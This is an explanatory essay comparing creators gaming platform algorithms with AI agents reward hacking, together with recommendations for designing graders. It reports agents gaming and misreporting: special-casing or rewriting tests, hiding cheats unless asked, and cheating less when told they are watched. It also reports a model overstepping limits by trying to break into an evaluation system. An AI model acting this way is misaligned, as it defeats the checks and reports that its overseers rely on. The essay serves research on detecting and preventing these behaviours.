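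Judged by incentive, information, means and way of learning, the main creator patterns come out as follows.

| Pattern | Among creators | Closest AI result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tricks added to good work | Padded videos | Padded answers and invented details | Transfers |
| Crowding at known thresholds | Videos just over ten minutes long | Code fitted to the visible tests | Transfers |
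| Repeated queries to a classifier | 15,300 words tried as video titles | Special cases added after failed test runs | Transfers in part |
| New exploits after each patch | A shift from thumbnails to video length | New loopholes after each new rule | Transfers in part |
| False shared theories | Fear of taking a break | No clear match | Mostly does not transfer to training; unknown for deployed agents |
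| Falsifying the measurement | Bot streams | Rewritten tests and altered timers | Transfers in part |
| Telling the designer about a fault | Parties' complaints to Facebook | Agents that report a faulty test | Does not transfer |
| Restraint from pride, reputation or fatigue | YouTubers who avoid clickbait | Less cheating after a one-sentence notice | Does not transfer |

### Cheap tricks and known thresholds

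Padding a video takes less work than improving it. A model has no working hours to save, so in RL a trick is easy if the model is likely to stumble on it. In Thaman's log-searching task, the honest search took about eight steps and the shortcut took two. If an agent got each step right 80% of the time, the shortcut would succeed in 64% of attempts and the honest search in 17%. Training would then have far more successful shortcuts to reinforce.

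Language models already add tricks to otherwise decent work. Wang and colleagues list verbosity and sycophancy among the main forms of reward hacking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models trained on human feedback that pad their answers to score better, and models that become more persuasive, so human evaluators accept wrong answers more often.

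Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier predict that content with more tricks will also have higher quality. This pattern is less likely to carry over to AI agents, because it depends on viewers leaving when the tricks outweigh the quality, while a grader has to score whatever it gets.

German YouTubers began making many videos just over ten minutes long only after a new tool showed them the rule. Training can push a model's answers past a threshold even when the model has no information about it. Suppose a grader gives one point to any answer of at least 500 words, and the model's attempts range from 400 to 600. Only the attempts that reach 500 words earn the point, so training makes long answers more likely. Once nearly every attempt passes 500 words, the scores are nearly all equal and training stops favoring longer answers, which leaves them bunched a little above the threshold. If every attempt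 had been 200 words, none would have earned the point, and training would not have favored longer answers at all.

Learning the rule can matter as much for a deployed agent as it did for the YouTubers. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Among single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that weren't told this, only 4 of 68 did. Team membership probably doesn't explain the gap, because single agents that weren't told also cheated in only 7% of cases. But the agents may have taken the statement as permission to cheat as well as information about the rule.

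### Probing a grader and getting round a patch

The creators who audited YouTube tried thousands of words because they couldn't read the classifier. Coding agents can often read their tests, so they have less need to probe. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) studied 55 cheats by Claude models on the same kind of impossible problem. In 16 of them, the agent wrote a special case for the faulty test before running any tests. The other 39 came after one or more failed runs.

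An agent facing a hidden grader has the same reason to probe it that creators have to probe a platform's algorithm, but it needs to see many of the grader's decisions to learn from them. Ghosh allowed three submissions per task, far too few for a search like the creators' audit. RL training has no such limit. Every scored attempt is in effect a query, even if the agent never sees the score, because the score changes the model's parameters. A hidden test can therefore still shape what the model learns to exploit.

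Models also learn to get around patches during training. Liu and colleagues extended five of their simulations from 10 rounds of patching to 100. In the airline ticket simulation, the model found 65 loopholes and the researchers' system accumulated 54 rules. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, later plans kept the old exploit but changed details to comply with the patches' wording. Across the 32 simulations based on real regulations, making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

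This resembles how creators adapted when YouTube began ranking videos by watch time. But the patches helped somewhat. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five long simulations, and the pass rate in the last round was also zero in four of the five.

Creators adapt continuously, but a deployed model can't adapt in this way because its parameters no longer change. Closing loopholes removed most of the exploits in Thaman's tests of finished models. Within a task, a deployed model can still try another approach if it sees that one has failed, and Liu and colleagues' untrained model found some loopholes just from reading the list of patches. Models adapt more when the developer trains the next version against the patched grader.

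### False theories need scarce feedback

A creator would need about 940 videos, or nine years' work, to test whether evening uploads help. A training run with equally noisy scores could get that many results from eight attempts at each of 118 tasks. Deng and colleagues trained their model on about 200 times as many tasks.

RL can still reinforce a useless habit that happens to appear in a successful attempt. But such a habit will appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the updates should roughly cancel out over many tasks. Training also lacks the reassurance that creators get from peers who say a habit works. Most of the conditions that sustain false theories among creators are therefore missing.

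A model still can't learn from actions it never tries, as Çağatan and Zhao's boat-race experiment showed. In the same way, a creator who never dares to take a break can't learn what would happen if they did.

A deployed agent is closer to the creator's position, because it may get only a handful of results and can sometimes read what other agents have tried. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had not seen anyone cheat. None cheated when the record was empty. Agents evidently draw conclusions from each other's results, and a small sample could mislead them.

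The cheats that spread in Vaid's experiments did work, however, so the agents weren't sharing a false theory. Written notes did little to spread cheating. New agents cheated 39% of the time with notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time with notes from an agent that hadn't. It is unknown whether teams of agents would keep up a habit that only seemed to work.

### When the agent can reach the measurement

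Michael Smith needed thousands of accounts to produce his fake streams, but a coding agent may need only one command to change its tests. Wu and Tang's small models learned to change their tests during training.

Some larger models look for opportunities to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, these versions searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, and did so more often late in RL training than early. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case in which a set-up mistake had made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security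 alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

But agents that can falsify a result often choose a milder cheat. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's study were special cases in the agent's own code, even though the agents could edit the tests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. The agents cheated in 467 runs and edited the test file in only 27 of them, probably in part because the instructions forbade editing it.

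The human evidence gives good reason to expect falsification where it is easy and is rewarded. Falsification appears rare among creators partly because creators can't access the counters, so its rarity is a poor guide to how agents will behave.

### Telling the designer about a fault

Political parties in Spain told Facebook that its ranking rewarded attacks, but kept making them. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Kimi K3 also reported a problem while exploiting it. It cheated in 83 of 120 runs, and in 70 of those 83 it clearly explained the conflict and asked for the test to be corrected.

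The resemblance doesn't show that the pattern carries over to AI agents, because agents lack the parties' reason for complaining. The parties expected to be better off if Facebook changed the ranking. A model in training gains nothing from a better grader, and if only passing the tests earns a reward, training does not reinforce an honest report.

What agents do instead depends heavily on the model. In Ozer and Nti's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never clearly explained the conflict. Across all models, the reasoning in 97% of cheating runs showed awareness of the conflict.

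Asking AI agents about their work can get them to explain their cheating. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated 52 times and never mentioned it unprompted. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats, including three by the smaller Haiku 5.5. Asking worked less well in AISI's cybersecurity tasks, where models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

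Clear instructions worked better still. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over a conflicting test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 runs, and the agents reported the conflict in 279. The original instructions had also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so much of the earlier cheating may have come from unclear priorities.

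A more general reminder may reduce cheating much less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. A prompt about the validity of the results lowered the rate by about six percentage points.

### Restraint without a reputation to lose

The educational YouTubers held back partly because they could lose their regular audience's trust, but an agent working on a single task has no such audience.

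Fatigue doesn't appear to carry over either. Some exhausted creators stopped trying to please the algorithm, but agents told that they had failed repeatedly and been criticised for it tried harder to pass. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, this raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%. The comparison was exploratory, and Ghosh found that a run of real test failures did not predict cheating.

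Agents do hold back for other reasons. Ghosh added one sentence to Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 impossible tasks, with these results:

| Sentence added | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

A creator who could lose a channel has reason to care about being watched. Sonnet had nothing comparable to lose, but it may have learned from human writing how people behave when watched, or its training may have penalized cheats that a monitor detected. The instruction that named the forbidden act without mentioning surveillance worked at least as well as the warnings.

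Warnings don't work on every model. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 runs to 26, and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus showed no clear change. For the main experiment's models combined, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A model's answers to questions about shortcuts are also a poor guide to whether it will take them. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs. Creators could similarly overstate their own restraint in interviews.

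Training can reduce reward hacking, though the improvement may not hold everywhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in early ones. Yet Sonnet 5.5, which never cheated in Ozer and Nti's tasks, cheated in 22% of Ghosh's impossible tasks when the prompt had no extra sentence. The tasks and instructions differed between the two studies, so whether the model cheats depends on the setting, and one test can't show that it never will.

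### What incentive theory adds

The case for using human evidence is strongest where the problem comes from the reward itself, whoever is responding to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard economic account. They consider a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker chooses efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximize

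$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 + \beta - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rates of pay, $\beta$ is a fixed wage and $C$ is the personal cost of the total effort. An hour on either task is equally tiring, so the worker spends every hour on the one that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task, $\alpha_2$ is zero, and any positive $\alpha_1$ draws all the effort away from it.

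In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage may be better, even though the scores are easy to measure. Unlike Ederer and colleagues' argument for hiding the rules, this argument doesn't require the worker to dislike risk, so it applies more readily to RL. A model rewarded only for passing tests may likewise stop writing readable code.

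Weakening the incentive is harder with a model than with a person. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but a model that gets the same score for every attempt learns nothing. Halving the reward has no effect either, because the usual way of calculating advantages divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns one point or half a point. To weaken the incentive, the developer has to stop training sooner or add another score that competes with the first.

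In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions to contracts. No contract covers every circumstance, because its writers can't foresee everything, some things are too hard to verify, and drafting takes effort. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable.

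Their example is a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either, because they know that breaking it would go against the employer's wishes, the law and ordinary decency.

Today's language models have learned a lot about such unwritten rules, but that isn't always enough, since some agents recognised a faulty test and cheated anyway. People learn what an employer would object to, and they also expect consequences or feel ashamed if they do it. If training rewards an agent for breaking a rule, having learned the rule may make little difference.

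### Objections to the human comparison

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that people bring their own goals to a job, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's goal. But they argue that a conflict can still arise when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

A critic could go further and say that RL isn't employment at all. An employee wants the wage, but RL changes a model's parameters whether or not the model wants anything. This difference matters much more for complaints and restraint, which in people depend on hopes, fears and loyalties, than for padding or crowding at a threshold, which need only varied attempts and a score.

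The distinction may blur as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that, over the course of RL, o3 reasoned more often about how it was being evaluated. A model that thinks about its score is more like an employee than one that has only picked up useful habits. But the same paper found less of this reasoning in GPT-5.5 than in the late version of o3, so developers can't assume it always increases.

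A further, practical objection is that researchers can study AI directly. Nobody can rerun YouTube's 2012 ranking change with a different reward, but Ozer and Nti's 600 main coding runs cost $14.23, and Ghosh's whole project cost about $318. A good experiment on AI agents should outweigh an analogy with creators.

Direct evidence also has limits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a much higher exploit rate than DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that RL encourages hacking, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that this comparison covers one model family under one test. Most experiments last only hours or days and use a grader the researchers built. On platforms, skilled people and designers who kept changing the reward have been adapting to each other for more than a decade.

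That history is most useful as a source of predictions to test, because theories of human rule-breaking may not hold for AI agents. Ozer and Nti tested predictions drawn from criminology. Their preregistered analysis found no reliable support for the predictions that pressure would increase cheating and that an auditor would reduce it. They did confirm that models' statements about shortcuts were a poor guide to their behavior.

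### People and models under the same rules

The best way to test the analogy would be to give people and models the same task with an exploitable score. METR's comparison of o3 with paid human participants came close, but it was informal.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). One task was to report ten die rolls, with higher pay for higher numbers. Another was to declare taxable income. Participants wrote instructions for an agent to do the reporting, and the researchers gave these instructions to other people and to language models.

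When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though complying earned them more. The models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task. This is good evidence that people have a restraint against cheating that has no equivalent in a model. But the models were following instructions, not learning from a reward, and even the newest dates from 2024. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty did less, which fits the difference between Ozer and Nti's precise instruction and *BAITBENCH*'s broader prompt.

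Two other studies compare people and AI agents on related abilities. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave two coding agents a question about immigration and support for social policy that human research teams had already studied. The human teams planned an average of 9.8 statistical analyses, while the agents planned 20.3 and 18.6. Nobody scored the results, so the study didn't test reward hacking, but an agent that tries more analyses has more chances to find a flattering one. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares how people and agents learn games and doesn't measure cheating. Between 21 and 30 college students played each of the games given to the agents, and the highest scorers earned extra pay.

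*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) draws on research about children who follow a request literally but ignore its intention. Models given conflicting goals also misread ambiguous requests in convenient ways. This similarity doesn't show whether children and models would exploit the same rule equally often. None of these studies compares people and models learning from the same faulty score over many rounds, which a full test of transfer would require.

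### What this means for designing graders

Developers should expect agents to find any threshold that earns a reward, and any test they can read or edit. The simplest precaution is to keep the final check where the agent can't access it. Ghosh copied each agent's files only after its container had stopped, then ran hidden tests in a separate container. A hidden test is much less useful if its result also sets the reward, because the agent will probe it on every training attempt. Developers therefore need some tests that never affect training, so they can see whether the true result is getting worse while the score rises.

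An AI judge can catch cheats that simple rules miss. In Ghosh's study, a judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to a protected record caught 27. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that a judge worked very well in clear cases and that extra hidden tests added little. But these judges only detected cheats. If a judge's verdict becomes part of the reward, training may favor cheats the judge overlooks, as may have happened with the persuasive models that Wei, Desai and colleagues penalized for forbidden tactics.

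Another check is to close a suspected loophole and test the answer again. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this method to label hacks. If a model copies a hint instead of solving a mathematics problem, it will fail when researchers replace the hint with a wrong one. The comparison doesn't require guessing what the model intended.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving work that is easy to measure and work that is hard to measure to different workers. An AI developer could likewise use RL for the parts of a job that a program can check reliably, and examples or human review for the rest. How well this would work is uncertain, because both kinds of training may still change the same model.

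Agents also need a reward for honestly reporting a faulty test, since they have no stake in improving the grader. But they could exploit this reward by reporting faults that don't exist. Suppose an agent solves a hard task 20% of the time and gets one point for success, but gets half a point for any report of a faulty test. It would score more than twice as much by reporting a fault every time as by trying the task. The grader should reward only correct reports, and some tasks should have sound tests so that false reports are easy to spot.

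The timing of a warning matters when agents work together. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating sharply if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. Once the shared record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Systems that let agents build on each other's work should run hidden checks before marking any work as accepted.

Developers should patch the underlying exploit, since a model in training can adapt to the wording of a rule. They also need to repeat their checks after the next round of training, because a deployed model that behaves well under a new rule may not have had the chance to learn a way around it.
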